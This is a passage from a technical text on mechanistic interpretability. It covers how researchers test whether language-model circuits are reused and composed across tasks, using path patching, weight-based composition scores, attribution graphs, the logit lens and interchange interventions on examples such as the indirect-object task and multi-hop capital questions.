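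The third prediction differs between the tasks. In f, the state is the answer and goes to the model's output, whereas in the composite task another sub-circuit has to use it. Composition therefore requires the shared component to have the same input and output in both tasks but to send that output to a different place in each. If the two tasks only share a procedure, such as copying a word from the prompt, the destination should be the same too.

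None of the first three checks is conclusive. Attention weights show where a head reads, but not what it takes from there, and a head's output may carry information in a form that doesn't resemble any token. The fourth check is harder to pass because the researcher has to predict a change that would probably not occur if they were wrong about the head's function.

### Copying names and copying colours

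Merullo and colleagues ran such a test on GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 384 attention heads. They used two tasks, IOI (the ring-giving task) and Colored Objects. A Colored Objects prompt gives one solved example, then lists objects such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 Medium ranks the right name above the other one in every IOI prompt. In Colored Objects, it always answers with one of the three listed colours, but gives the right one only 49.6% of the time.

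In the name task, early heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice. Three inhibition heads use this information to make later heads, called mover heads, attend less to "Robert". The mover heads then attend to "Matthew" and copy it to the output. A negative mover head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, in this case "Robert". In the colour task, early heads detect that "pencil" occurs twice. Three content gatherer heads bring information about the pencil to the last position, and mover heads attend to a colour and copy it. So the model uses the repeated word to rule out an answer in the name task and to find the answer in the colour task.

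Merullo and colleagues traced both circuits with path patching, a form of activation patching that isolates chosen connections, and kept the top 2% of heads. Of the 32 heads in the two circuits, 25 belong to both. Of the other seven, the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head matter only for the names task, and the three content gatherers matter only for the colours task.

Merullo and colleagues found that the most important mover heads attend to names in one task and to colour words in the other. In both, the more a head attends to a word, the more strongly it promotes that word. To check the content gatherers, they blocked these heads' attention to the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, about what guessing among three colours would give, while the same intervention on random heads from the same layers left it at 49.9%.

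The inhibition heads are also active in the colour task, but they spread their attention over all three colours, including the right one, which slightly weakens the model's preference for the right answer. If inhibition heads affect mover heads in the same way in both tasks, making the inhibition heads attend to the wrong colours should make the mover heads attend to those colours less. To test this, Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours (black and yellow in the example).

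Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Forcing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and forcing only the negative mover head raised it to 78.1%. The mover heads also changed as predicted. After the intervention on the inhibition heads, the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7 percentage points on average, and their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7. Their contribution to the right answer's logit roughly tripled. Heads that had mattered more for the answer beforehand tended to gain more, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

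These changes in the mover heads are better evidence of reuse than the gain in accuracy. The negative mover head lowers the logit of any word it attends to, so pointing it at two wrong answers would raise accuracy even if the two tasks had nothing else in common. The inhibition heads work mostly through the mover heads. One inhibition head also lowers logits directly, but Merullo and colleagues report that this effect is too small to explain the gain.

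### What the repair leaves open

The researchers, not the model, identified the two wrong colours to suppress, so 93.7% doesn't measure a hidden ability to answer questions about colours. The result shows that the connection between inhibition and mover heads still works when the prompt is about colours, but not that the model uses this connection to answer such questions. In the unmodified model, the inhibition heads were a slight hindrance. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the information about which object the question concerns may reach the last position too late for these heads to use.

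The 25 out of 32 figure depends on the 2% threshold, which Merullo and colleagues set as low as they could while still including the components they had identified in both circuits. They also chose the colour task because its strategy looked similar to IOI's. The circuits for two less similar tasks overlapped less with these two. Of the 18 components in GPT-2 Medium's circuit for Greater-Than, three belong to the IOI circuit and four to the colour circuit. Of the 16 in its circuit for naming a country's capital, four belong to both.

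Those four are all mover heads, and whether they do the same job in both tasks depends on how the job is described. In IOI, a mover head attends to "Matthew" and promotes "Matthew". When the prompt is "The capital of France is", it attends to "France" and promotes "Paris", apparently because earlier MLP blocks have added facts about France at that position. The head does the same job in both tasks if that job is to move information from wherever it attends, but not if it is to copy the word it attends to. A researcher who chooses the description after seeing the results can make almost any shared head appear to do the same job in both tasks.

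Merullo and colleagues also compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the answer in each task in two larger models. The tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But of the ten most important IOI heads in GPT-2 XL, four acted as mover heads in both tasks and one acted as a negative mover head in both. A larger model has more ways to produce the same result, so the highest-ranked heads can differ even when the tasks use similar functions. This comparison was preliminary and covered only the last step, and GPT-2 XL is small and old by current standards.

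Other researchers have since found that tasks can share functions without using identical parts. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studies contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to reuse what its prompt contains. Searches on different kinds of relation found different sets of attention heads, but the sets repeatedly shared a core whose effect carried over between relations. *Weight Patching* (2026) compares six instruction-following tasks. In all of them, attention heads mainly routed information while neurons mainly stored it or produced the output. But restoring 2,000 neurons selected for one task usually helped that task most, so the tasks relied on partly different neurons.

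### One head with several outputs

The same head can also write different things in different tasks. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) projected the output of heads onto the vocabulary and looked for heads that describe the task instead of giving the answer, which they call lexical task heads. When the prompt asks for the capital of Japan, one head in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B writes tokens such as "cities". When the prompt asks who makes a product, the same head writes "companies". An overlap count would record this head as shared by the two tasks, even though its output differs between them.

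Yang and colleagues tested whether such heads keep the same function when only the style of the prompt changes. One style describes the task in words ("The capital city of Japan is"), and the other gives examples ("Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). Across 17 tasks, the two styles shared an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads. To test whether the heads' outputs were also equivalent, the researchers averaged the outputs over many prompts of one style, scaled them up and inserted them into bare prompts such as "Japan:", which the model had answered incorrectly.

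Outputs from either style raised accuracy by similar amounts. As a control, the researchers also used outputs from prompts about a related task, such as naming Japan's currency, and these did not have the same effect. They inserted activations into the same heads every time and changed only the prompts the activations came from, so the effect must depend on what the heads output as well as which heads are used.

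The criterion for a lexical task head is loose, however. A head qualifies if, in at least 10% of prompts, at least one of its top ten tokens is on a prepared list of words about the task. The heads account for 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task, so models must also represent tasks in other ways. Yang and colleagues also tried two-step tasks, such as naming the capital of the country where a park is located. Activating the heads for both steps recovered 12–50% of performance. This suggests that the model represents what both steps are, but not that it performs the first and uses the result in the second.

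A shared head can help in one task and hinder in another. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) gave three small Pythia models tasks in which they had to infer from four examples the rule for labelling pairs of numbers A or B. Some of the heads that responded to the labels supported the correct answer, and others suppressed it. Switching off the suppressing heads raised accuracy in all six combinations of model and task, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In Pythia-410M, a group of heads that suppressed correct answers in one of these tasks supported them when the model had to give a word's opposite.

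Heads with opposite effects can also cancel each other out. For one rule task in Pythia-410M, removing the supporting heads reduced the model's preference for the correct label by 0.25 (in log-probability), removing the suppressing heads increased it by 0.29, and removing both left it almost unchanged. A researcher who ablated only the whole group might conclude that it does nothing. However, Pythia-410M was right only 54.6% of the time on this task, compared with about 50% for guessing, so these heads may behave differently in a model that has learned the rule.

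### The same facts under two instructions

Different tasks usually involve different prompts, so a component may behave differently only because it receives different information. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, kept the facts constant across two tasks. Each prompt states whether each of the links A→B, B→C and A→C is present in a network of three points. Under the "compose path" instruction, the model must determine whether A→B and B→C are both present. The "read direct edge" instruction concerns only A→C. If the first two links are present and the third is absent, the correct answer is "true" for "compose path" and "false" for "read direct edge".

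They used five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Falcon families. In each, they selected three attention heads at increasing depths, H1 to H3, and one later point in the residual stream. To measure how much a head influences a later site, they pushed the head's output two standard deviations in each direction along the line that best separates the two instructions:

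influence = (z⁺ − z⁻) / 4

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the later site's positions after the two pushes, also in standard deviations. In the smallest Falcon model, H1's influence on H3 more than doubled between "compose path" and "read direct edge", from 0.011 to 0.024. Its influence on H2 went from −0.015 to 0.001. All these values are small, but the pattern of influence changed with the instruction in every model, although the heads and the facts stayed the same.

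Mohapatra and Bassett also report that this pattern of influence changed more than the pattern of importance, meaning how much each site contributes to the correct answer. That comparison is less secure because the residual-stream site is so much more important than the three heads that it hides changes among them. When the researchers left that site out, influence changed more than importance in two models and less in the other two, and none of these differences was statistically clear.

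In a second experiment, the researchers changed the model's internal state and left the written instruction alone. The prompt asked Gemma 2 9B or Qwen3 14B whether the link in fact 1 was present. Before layer 12, they added the average difference between activations for "fact 2" and "fact 1" questions. Between them, this edit and its reverse switched the model's answer on all 512 prompts where the two facts required different answers. Random edits of the same size never changed an answer.

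The heads now responded to a different fact. In Gemma, the average squared change in H2's output in response to a change in fact 1 fell from 81.6 to 8.4, while the average for fact 2 rose from 6.5 to 83.5. Labeling H2 as the head that reads fact 1 would therefore be a mistake, but its function could still be constant if it reads whichever fact the model's internal state specifies. Individually, H2 and H3 have little effect on the answer, since restoring either one to its normal output reversed less than 2% of the shift the edit had caused.

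### Response maps

The edit may also have changed how H2 affects H3. To test this, Mohapatra and Bassett built a response map for each prompt before the edit and another after it. They pushed H2's output back and forth along two directions related to the facts and recorded the resulting differences, aₖ at H2 and bₖ at H3. The map is a matrix:

M = ½ Σ bₖ aₖᵀ / ‖aₖ‖², for k = 1, 2

Multiplying M by a new change at H2 gives a predicted change at H3. For the new change, the researchers replaced H2's output with its output from a prompt in which one fact was different. If H2 affected H3 in the same way before and after the edit, the two maps would be the same, and their average would predict as well as the map for the current state. These are the mean squared errors:

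| Prediction | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| No change at H3 | 0.041 | 0.124 |
| Average of the two maps | 0.016 | 0.105 |
| Map for the current state | 0.007 | 0.100 |
| Reduction in error compared with the average map | 53.6% | 5.0% |

The last row may differ between Gemma and Qwen because the maps describe Gemma's heads better, rather than because H2's effect on H3 depends far more on the task in Gemma. Compared with predicting no change, the map for the current state reduces the error by 82% in Gemma but only 19% in Qwen. A map built from two directions can't account for changes in any other direction, and it treats the relationship between the heads as linear. If both maps describe Qwen's heads poorly, choosing the right one can't improve the prediction much. The gain in Qwen is statistically reliable, but its size is a poor measure of how much the connection changes. Each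 map also applies only to the prompt on which the researchers measured it, so they have not yet shown that a map from one prompt can predict what happens on another.

A third experiment used versions of both models that the researchers had fine-tuned on such networks. The models were asked whether two links were both present, so changing one link changed the answer only when the other was present. When the link could decide the answer, the same push to H2 produced a squared response at H3 that was 1.4 times as large in Gemma, and 1.5 times as large in Qwen, as when it could not. So the same output can have different effects downstream.

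These results are consistent with composition, because a sub-circuit's result has to go somewhere else when it becomes an intermediate step. But they show that a component's influence in f doesn't reliably predict its influence in the composite task, so researchers have to measure it in both tasks.

### When the answers use the same words

When two tasks use the same answer format, this can inflate the overlap between their circuits and make it hard to tell what a shared head does. For example, Li and colleagues tested eight heads in Pythia-410M on both rows of symbols and English reports. The model had to choose between "yes" and "no" in both tasks, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the heads might weigh evidence or might only help to write the answer.

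In a further experiment with the symbols, the heads' effect depended on the answer words. Li and colleagues chose heads for their effect on the model's preference between the arbitrary words "various" and "successful", then tested the same heads with other pairs. Ablating them removed 77% of the effect of the symbol counts when the answers were "yes" and "no", but only 38% when they were "cat" and "dog". Ablating heads selected for "cat" and "dog" removed 64%, and these heads overlapped little with the original set (Jaccard index 0.24). Across 256 pairs of words and four ways of ordering the symbols, the original heads met the researchers' standard for a strong effect in only 6% of cases.

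The Dallas tasks have the same weakness, because "Austin" is the answer to both g and the composite question. Besides using the control task whose answers are cities, the researcher can offer Austin and Sacramento as options A and B and ask for the letter. A head that looks up capitals should still matter, but one that only writes city names should matter much less.

### What a claim of functional reuse needs

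Before claiming that a component does the same job in both tasks, a researcher should describe that job specifically enough that the description could turn out to be false. "Moves information to the last position" is too vague because it would fit a great many attention heads. "Copies the word it attends to" is specific enough, and it is false of a mover head that attends to "France" and promotes "Paris". The researcher should then measure what the component reads and writes in both tasks, and whether it supports or suppresses the correct answer.

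To show that a component does the same job in both tasks, researchers also need to design an intervention on one task and predict its effects on the other, including its effects on particular later components as well as the answer. Three controls help rule out simpler explanations: repeating the intervention on random heads from the same layers, using activations from a related task, and testing a version of the task with different answer words. Researchers must also check that the component does this job in the unmodified model, because forcing a head to attend to certain words shows only what would happen if it attended to them, not whether it normally does.

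The mover heads in GPT-2 Medium meet most of these requirements. They copy words in both tasks without intervention, and they respond as predicted when the inhibition heads change. But neither task is a step in the other. For the Dallas question, a researcher would need comparable evidence about the components that supply Texas, and would then need to identify which components use that information.

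## Tracing the connection from one sub-circuit to the next

If a model answers the Dallas question by composition, the components that look up a capital must use the output of the components that identified Texas. Finding both groups active on the same prompt doesn't show this, because the answer could still come from a stored link between Dallas and Austin. Researchers can look for the connection by intervening on a single path through the model, calculating from the weights which components can affect each other, or replacing parts of the model with a more readable substitute and tracing the steps in that.

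### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching gives a head's total effect, but not which later component passed the effect on. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to measure one connection at a time. The researcher chooses a sender, usually an attention head, and a receiver, which can be the queries, keys or values of a later head or the final state of the stream. The original prompt might be "Matthew and Robert had fun at school. Robert gave a ring to", and the new prompt the same text with three unrelated names. The method then takes four forward passes:

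1. Run the model on the new prompt and store all activations.
2. Run it on the original prompt and store all activations.
3. Run it on the original prompt with the sender's output from pass 1, holding every other attention head at its output from pass 2. Record the input that the receiver would now get.
4. Run it on the original prompt once more, replacing only the receiver's input with the recorded one. Everything after the receiver recomputes as usual.

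The connection's effect is how much the logit difference falls from the normal run to pass 4. In an invented example, the difference is normally 4, ordinary patching of the sender lowers it to 1, and path patching from the sender to one receiver lowers it to 1.5. Most of the sender's effect then seems to go through this receiver, although the effects of separate paths may not add up to the total.

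Holding the other heads fixed in pass 3 cuts every route that runs through a head in between. The MLP blocks still recompute, so a "direct" connection can include an MLP block that changes the information on the way. On the Dallas question, that block might be the component that looks up the capital, so a researcher would want to make the MLP blocks receivers as well.

### The indirect-object circuit

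Wang and colleagues used path patching to find how GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads, predicts who receives the ring. They started at the output and worked backwards. With the final state of the stream as the receiver, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Three of them, the mover heads, raise the logit of the correct name. To check that these heads copy names, they calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five tokens with the highest logits in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

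The next receivers were the mover heads' queries, which determine where these heads attend. Four inhibition heads had a clear effect on them. When the researchers patched all four connections together, the mover heads attended more to the first "Robert" and less to "Matthew". The inhibition heads' values depend on heads at the second "Robert" that detect the repetition. Some of these attend to the first "Robert", and others are induction heads, which again rely on previous-token heads.

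| Heads | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Mark the word after the first "Robert" as preceded by "Robert" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Attend from the second "Robert" to the first |
| Induction | 4 | Attend from the second "Robert" to the word after the first |
| Inhibition | 4 | Turn the mover heads away from "Robert" |
| Mover | 3 | Attend to "Matthew" and copy it to the output |
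| Negative mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup mover | 8 | Copy the name if the mover heads are ablated |

The circuit has 26 attention heads. With all other heads ablated and the MLP blocks left intact, its logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, a faithfulness of 87%.

### What the heads pass on

A connection is better evidence of composition if we know what information travels along it. Wang and colleagues considered two signals the inhibition heads might send, the name to avoid and the position to avoid. They built sentences that changed one but not the other, then patched the inhibition heads' outputs from those sentences into the original run. The logit difference, normally 3.55, changed as follows.

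| Name in the message | Original position | Position of the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

If p is 1 for the original position and −1 for the wrong one, and n is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the other name, then

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99n

The position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. It also seems to be relative, since adding text at the start of the prompt made no difference.

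The position comes from the heads that detect the repetition. Replacing their outputs with those from sentences with a different position produced at least 88% of the reduction in logit difference caused by patching the inhibition heads. Using outputs from sentences with new names in the same positions produced less than 8% of that reduction. So one group of heads computes where the repeated name first occurred, and another group uses the result to reduce attention to that position. This is evidence that steps are connected in a real language model, and of what information passes between them. It doesn't establish composition of two skills in the sense needed for the Dallas question, because nobody has shown that the detecting heads form the circuit for a task that the model also performs separately.

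The account also led to a successful prediction. If the model identifies the wrong name because it is repeated, repeating the right name as well should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned the recipient again, the model preferred the wrong name in 23% of prompts, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of the giver had no such effect.

### What the circuit leaves out

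The 87% figure is a poor guide to how complete the circuit is. A smaller version without the backup and negative heads came closer to the full model, within 0.1 points of its logit difference. Wang and colleagues also searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the model differently, and found some that separated the two by 3.09 points, almost as much as the original logit difference. They left the MLP blocks unexplained. Ablating any one of these after the first did little harm, but the model failed when they ablated all of them.

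Later researchers have confirmed the outline and revised parts of it. Merullo and colleagues found all the same types of head in GPT-2 Medium, but the negative mover head behaved differently. In GPT-2 Small, these heads attend to all the names, and Wang and colleagues guessed that they make the model's predictions less confident. In GPT-2 Medium, the head attends only to the second "Robert" and lowers the logit of that name, which helps the model choose the right name. The statistical tests described earlier also showed that some of the original circuit's edges are unnecessary. Wang and colleagues report that the model ranks the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of prompts, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% and treats about 80% as normal for the task. The two figures may not measure the same thing.

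To apply path patching to the Dallas question, a researcher could use the components shared with the circuit of f as senders and those shared with the circuit of g as receivers. If the model composes f and g, much of the effect of changing the city should pass from the senders to the receivers. If it uses a direct mechanism instead, the effect should bypass the receivers, for instance by going straight to the output.

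### Connections in the weights

Path patching needs prompts, and its results hold for those prompts. The weights can show which heads are able to communicate at all. For an earlier head, let O₁ be the matrix that turns what it attends to into what it writes. For a later head, let O₂ be the same kind of matrix, and let W₂ be the product of its query and key matrices. Elhage and colleagues measured how far the later head reads what the earlier one writes with three composition scores:

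Q-composition = ‖W₂ᵀ O₁‖ / (‖W₂‖ ‖O₁‖)

K-composition = ‖W₂ O₁‖ / (‖W₂‖ ‖O₁‖)

V-composition = ‖O₂ O₁‖ / (‖O₂‖ ‖O₁‖)

Here ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 0 if the later head reads nothing that the earlier one writes, and it can't exceed 1. Random matrices also score above 0, so researchers usually subtract the average score of random matrices with the same shape.

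These scores work well in two-layer models but poorly in larger ones. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) calculated them for pairs of heads in GPT-2 Small that path patching had shown to interact, and these pairs didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. One reason could be that a head writes in many directions and a later head may read only one of them. For example, if the earlier head writes equally strongly in 64 directions and the later head reads exactly one, the score is only 1/√64 = 0.125, even though the later head depends on nothing else.

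They therefore split each head's matrix into simpler parts with a singular value decomposition:

O₁ = Σ sᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ, for i = 1, …, 64

Each term reads one direction of the stream and writes one direction, with strength sᵢ. When the researchers scored each term separately, single terms stood out. In one inhibition head, one term's score for connecting to a mover head was five standard deviations above the average for that head's terms. A duplicate-token head connected to the inhibition heads through two terms. No term stood out for previous-token heads and induction heads, which communicate through keys.

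To test whether the model uses these channels, Merullo and colleagues removed one term at a time from the weights. They measured the mover head's attention to the right name minus its attention to the first mention of the wrong name. Removing the highest-scoring term from an inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7–14%, although for one of the four heads it had little effect. They also replaced an inhibition head's output with a point on the line that its term writes to. Moving the point one way made the mover head attend less to the first name in the sentence, and moving it the other way made it attend less to the second, whichever name was correct. The channel therefore carries a name's position, as Wang and colleagues had inferred from their altered sentences.

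The same channels affect a different task, in which the prompt lists several objects, then lists all but one of them again, and the model has to name the missing one. When researchers set three channels according to the position of the right answer, accuracy with three objects rose from 64% to 86%. The improvement relied on the researchers supplying that position, so it doesn't reflect a skill the model already had. But the experiment suggests that a connection can limit what a chain of sub-circuits can do. Different regions of the space formed by the three channels made the mover head attend to different objects, and these regions became small and fragmented once there were about nine or ten objects.

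A strong connection in the weights can also go unused. Merullo and colleagues found a head in layer 8 with a term that connects strongly to the same mover head, but removing this term changed the mover head's preference between the names by less than 0.01. On ordinary text, the layer 8 head tends to attend to plausible continuations, such as "pork" when the current word is "eating" but not when it is "drinking", so it may communicate with the mover head on other prompts. The weights determine how the mover head would respond to a signal in that direction, but the layer 8 head only sends one on some prompts. Even then, the signal may be too weak to change where the mover head attends. High scores therefore only identify candidates to test with path patching. A low score doesn't rule out a connection, because the scores ignore routes that pass through an MLP block.

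The method has had only limited testing outside GPT-2. In Pythia-160M, an inhibition head also reaches a mover head mainly through one term. The query and key scores can't be defined as cleanly in models that use rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding word order, because how well a query matches a key depends on the distance between their positions.

### Attribution graphs

MLP blocks are an obstacle for both methods, since each block does many things at once. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced them with transcoders. A transcoder is a separate network that learns to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input, using a very large set of features of which only a few are active at a time. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues trained at Anthropic, a feature reads the stream in one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and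 all later ones:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ D(k→ℓ) a(k), for k = 1, …, ℓ

Here x(ℓ) is the stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ(ℓ) the reconstructed output of its MLP block. E and D are learned matrices, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The training loss penalises both reconstruction errors and the number and strength of active features.

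Replacing a model's MLP blocks with transcoders produces a replacement model. For an 18-layer test model, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of prompts, counting only those where the original was right but less than 80% confident. To study a single prompt, the researchers add an error term to restore the part of each MLP output that the transcoders miss, and hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their original values. The outputs then match exactly because the method guarantees it, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

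With attention and normalisation fixed, active features affect one another linearly. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the combined weight of all direct routes to the target. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. A complete attribution graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning removes about 90% of the nodes at the cost of about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. What remains is often still hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers group similar features by hand, which leaves room for interpretation.

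They then test the graph on the original model, usually by reversing the sign of a group's activations and checking whether the downstream groups change as the graph's edges imply. This can distinguish a chain from two parallel routes. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has one path from "plays" and "sport", which favours sports in general, and another from "Michael Jordan", which favours basketball. Suppressing either starting point greatly reduced the logit of "basketball" but had much less effect on the other starting point. In a chain, suppressing the earlier step should also weaken the later one, so the model is adding up two cues here.

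### Adding 36 and 59

The prompt "calc: 36+59=" gives a clearer chain. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, computes the sum along several paths. In one path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a feature for that pair, which feeds features for sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum, and one contains a feature for sums near 92. Together, the last digit and the rough size give 95.

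Suppressing the feature for either final digit weakened everything later on the final-digit path but left the size estimates mostly intact. With the 6 suppressed, the model confidently answered 98, which has the same final digit as 9 + 9. With the 9 suppressed, it answered 91, although 6 + 6 would give a final digit of 2, so Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading too much into the exact numbers. Suppressing the size features weakened the size estimates but not the final digit.

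The feature for the pair of digits is an intermediate result that this architecture needs. A feature adds up its inputs and then applies a threshold. If it read the two numbers directly, its input for x + y would have the form p(x) + q(y), plus a constant that we can ignore. But then

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

A feature that responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 has positive values in both brackets on the left. At least one bracket on the right must then be positive, so the feature also responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which do not sum to 5. A single step therefore cannot produce a feature for "the sum is 5", but such a feature is easy to build from features for particular pairs of numbers.

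The model uses the same pair feature for every sum of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. In companion work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers also found the feature active in texts without an explicit sum. One was a citation whose year of publication can be calculated from the journal's volume number and the year the journal began. This comes closer to composition than overlap between two arithmetic formats does, because the model has to recall when the journal began before it can add. To demonstrate composition, a researcher would still have to show that changing the recalled year changes the input to the addition features and, through them, the answer.

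### Connections that hold across prompts

An attribution graph describes one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also calculated a weight between two features that is the same for every prompt, by multiplying the direction in which one feature writes by the direction that the other reads. As with attention heads, many strong weights turned out to be irrelevant. Millions of features share the stream, so two that are never active together can have a large weight between them by accident, a problem known as interference. To reduce it, the researchers multiplied the weight V by a measure of how often and how strongly the features are active together:

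adjusted weight = V · E[a(s) a(t)] / E[a(t)]

where E is the average over many texts. The result is zero for two features that are never active together, and many more of the highest-ranked connections made sense after the adjustment. But it can also give a high rank to a pair with a tiny weight merely because the features often appear together, and it handles inhibition badly. A high adjusted weight still needs an intervention to confirm it.

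### What the graphs miss

Attribution graphs provide satisfying insight on about 25% of prompts, according to Knowledge Atlas, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's research. If that is right, the published examples show the method working better than it usually does, and failing to find a chain in a graph is only weak evidence that the model lacks one.

Error terms can make tracing fail. They have no incoming edges because the transcoder doesn't explain what produces them. If the link between two sub-circuits runs through an error term, the graph won't trace the later sub-circuit's input back to the earlier one. The PyPI package *circuit-tracer*, which computes these graphs for other models, includes error terms as nodes, so a researcher can check how much of a feature's input comes from them.

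Holding attention fixed is a more serious limitation, as it was for relevance patching, because the graph can't show why a head attends where it does. A graph for the ring sentence would include the copying of "Matthew" but omit how the inhibition heads make the mover heads attend to that name. Testing the graph by intervention wouldn't reveal the omission, because Ameisen and colleagues hold attention fixed in those tests too.

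Anthropic's researchers described a partial remedy on their site, Transformer Circuits Thread, in 2025. An attention score is a product of the stream at two positions, and features approximate the stream at each. If a(r) and b(s) are the activations of features at the two positions, and d(r) and d(s) are their directions, then

score ≈ Σ Σ a(r) b(s) d(r)ᵀ W d(s)

with further terms for a bias and for whatever the features fail to capture. Each pair of features gets its own share of the score, so a researcher can see which pairs make the head attend to a position. The list is long: a hundred active features at each position give 10,000 pairs for a single score of a single head. Another approach is to train models whose attention is easier to trace in the first place, and Barez and colleagues list attention-sparse training among the methods for making a model interpretable by design. That would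 help us study new models, but it wouldn't tell us how existing ones connect their sub-circuits.

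## Whether the model computes an intermediate result and uses it

Path patching and attribution graphs can show that one group of components affects another. For the Dallas question, composition also requires that the first group pass on a particular value, Texas, and that the second group turn that value into Austin. A researcher can decode the model's internal states to establish that it represents Texas while it works on the question, but must also intervene on that representation to establish that the answer depends on it.

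### Reading a state before the last layer

The simplest decoding method is the logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist described in 2020. Normally, only the state of the stream after the last layer passes through the final normalisation and the final matrix U. The logit lens sends an earlier state through them:

logits(ℓ) = U · norm(h(ℓ))

Hugging Face's article *J-Space* explains the result as the token the model would produce if all later layers added nothing. Its example is a question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. If "spider" ranks near the top in a middle layer, the model has presumably identified the animal, since the word is in neither the question nor the answer. Researchers often report a token's reciprocal rank, which is 1 for the top token, 1/2 for the second, and so on.

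The logit lens works only if the middle layers represent a word in roughly the same direction as the output does. The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), relaxes this assumption by inserting a matrix:

logits(ℓ) = U · norm(J(ℓ) h(ℓ))

J(ℓ) contains the derivatives of the final state with respect to the state at layer ℓ, averaged over many texts and positions. A word therefore ranks high if states like this one usually make the model more likely to produce it later. Because J(ℓ) is an average, it doesn't show what the model does differently in a particular context.

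Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, has the model describe one of its own states. The researcher copies the state at one token and layer into a second prompt, in place of a placeholder word, and lets the model continue. One prompt gives short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung before the placeholder. If the copied state represents Texas, the continuation should describe Texas. Another prompt lists several unrelated tokens, each written twice, and the model should then output the token that the copied state represents.

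Patchscopes can decode states that are unreadable with the logit lens, but the second run also does some computation. If the copied state represents only Dallas, the model may well describe it as a city in Texas. A researcher who counts every mention of Texas as a successful decoding would then wrongly conclude that the step from Dallas to Texas happened in the original run.

### Present but unused

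Even if the decoding is correct, the model may not use the decoded result to answer. The word "Dallas" may lead the model to represent Texas, oil or a football team whatever the prompt asks. If the model then answers from a stored link between Dallas and Austin, the logit lens will show Texas in a middle layer and Austin in a later one, as composition predicts. The football question is a useful control here too. If Texas is just as visible while the model answers that question, decoding Texas in the composite task is weak evidence of composition.

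Another way to check whether the model uses the intermediate result is to compare questions it answers correctly with those it gets wrong. When Khandelwal and Pavlick looked at each task separately, the intermediate result was often easy to decode even when the model answered wrongly. When they pooled all the tasks, it was much easier to decode on correctly answered questions, but they attribute this difference mainly to an uneven mix of tasks, so it is weak evidence that the model needs the intermediate result.

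The intermediate result may be present even when researchers fail to decode it. The model may represent Texas in a form that doesn't resemble any token, or spread it over several positions. Names that take several tokens are also harder to detect, because the logit lens scores one token at a time and researchers usually look only for the first.

### Putting Oakland's state into the Dallas run

An interchange intervention tests whether the model uses an intermediate result. The researcher runs the model on "The capital of the state that contains Oakland is" and stores its activations, then runs it on the Dallas prompt and replaces one activation with the corresponding stored activation. If the replaced activation represents the state, and the model uses it to find the capital, the answer should change from Austin to Sacramento.

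Whether this outcome means anything depends on where the researcher makes the replacement.

| Activation taken from the Oakland run | What it may contain | If the answer becomes Sacramento |
|---|---|---|
| The embedding of the city's name | Oakland | The model has simply answered the question about Oakland |
| The stream in a middle layer, where California is decodable | California, but also Oakland or Sacramento | The answer depends on something here that differs between the cities |
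| The stream at the last position after the last layer | Sacramento | The patch has delivered a finished answer |

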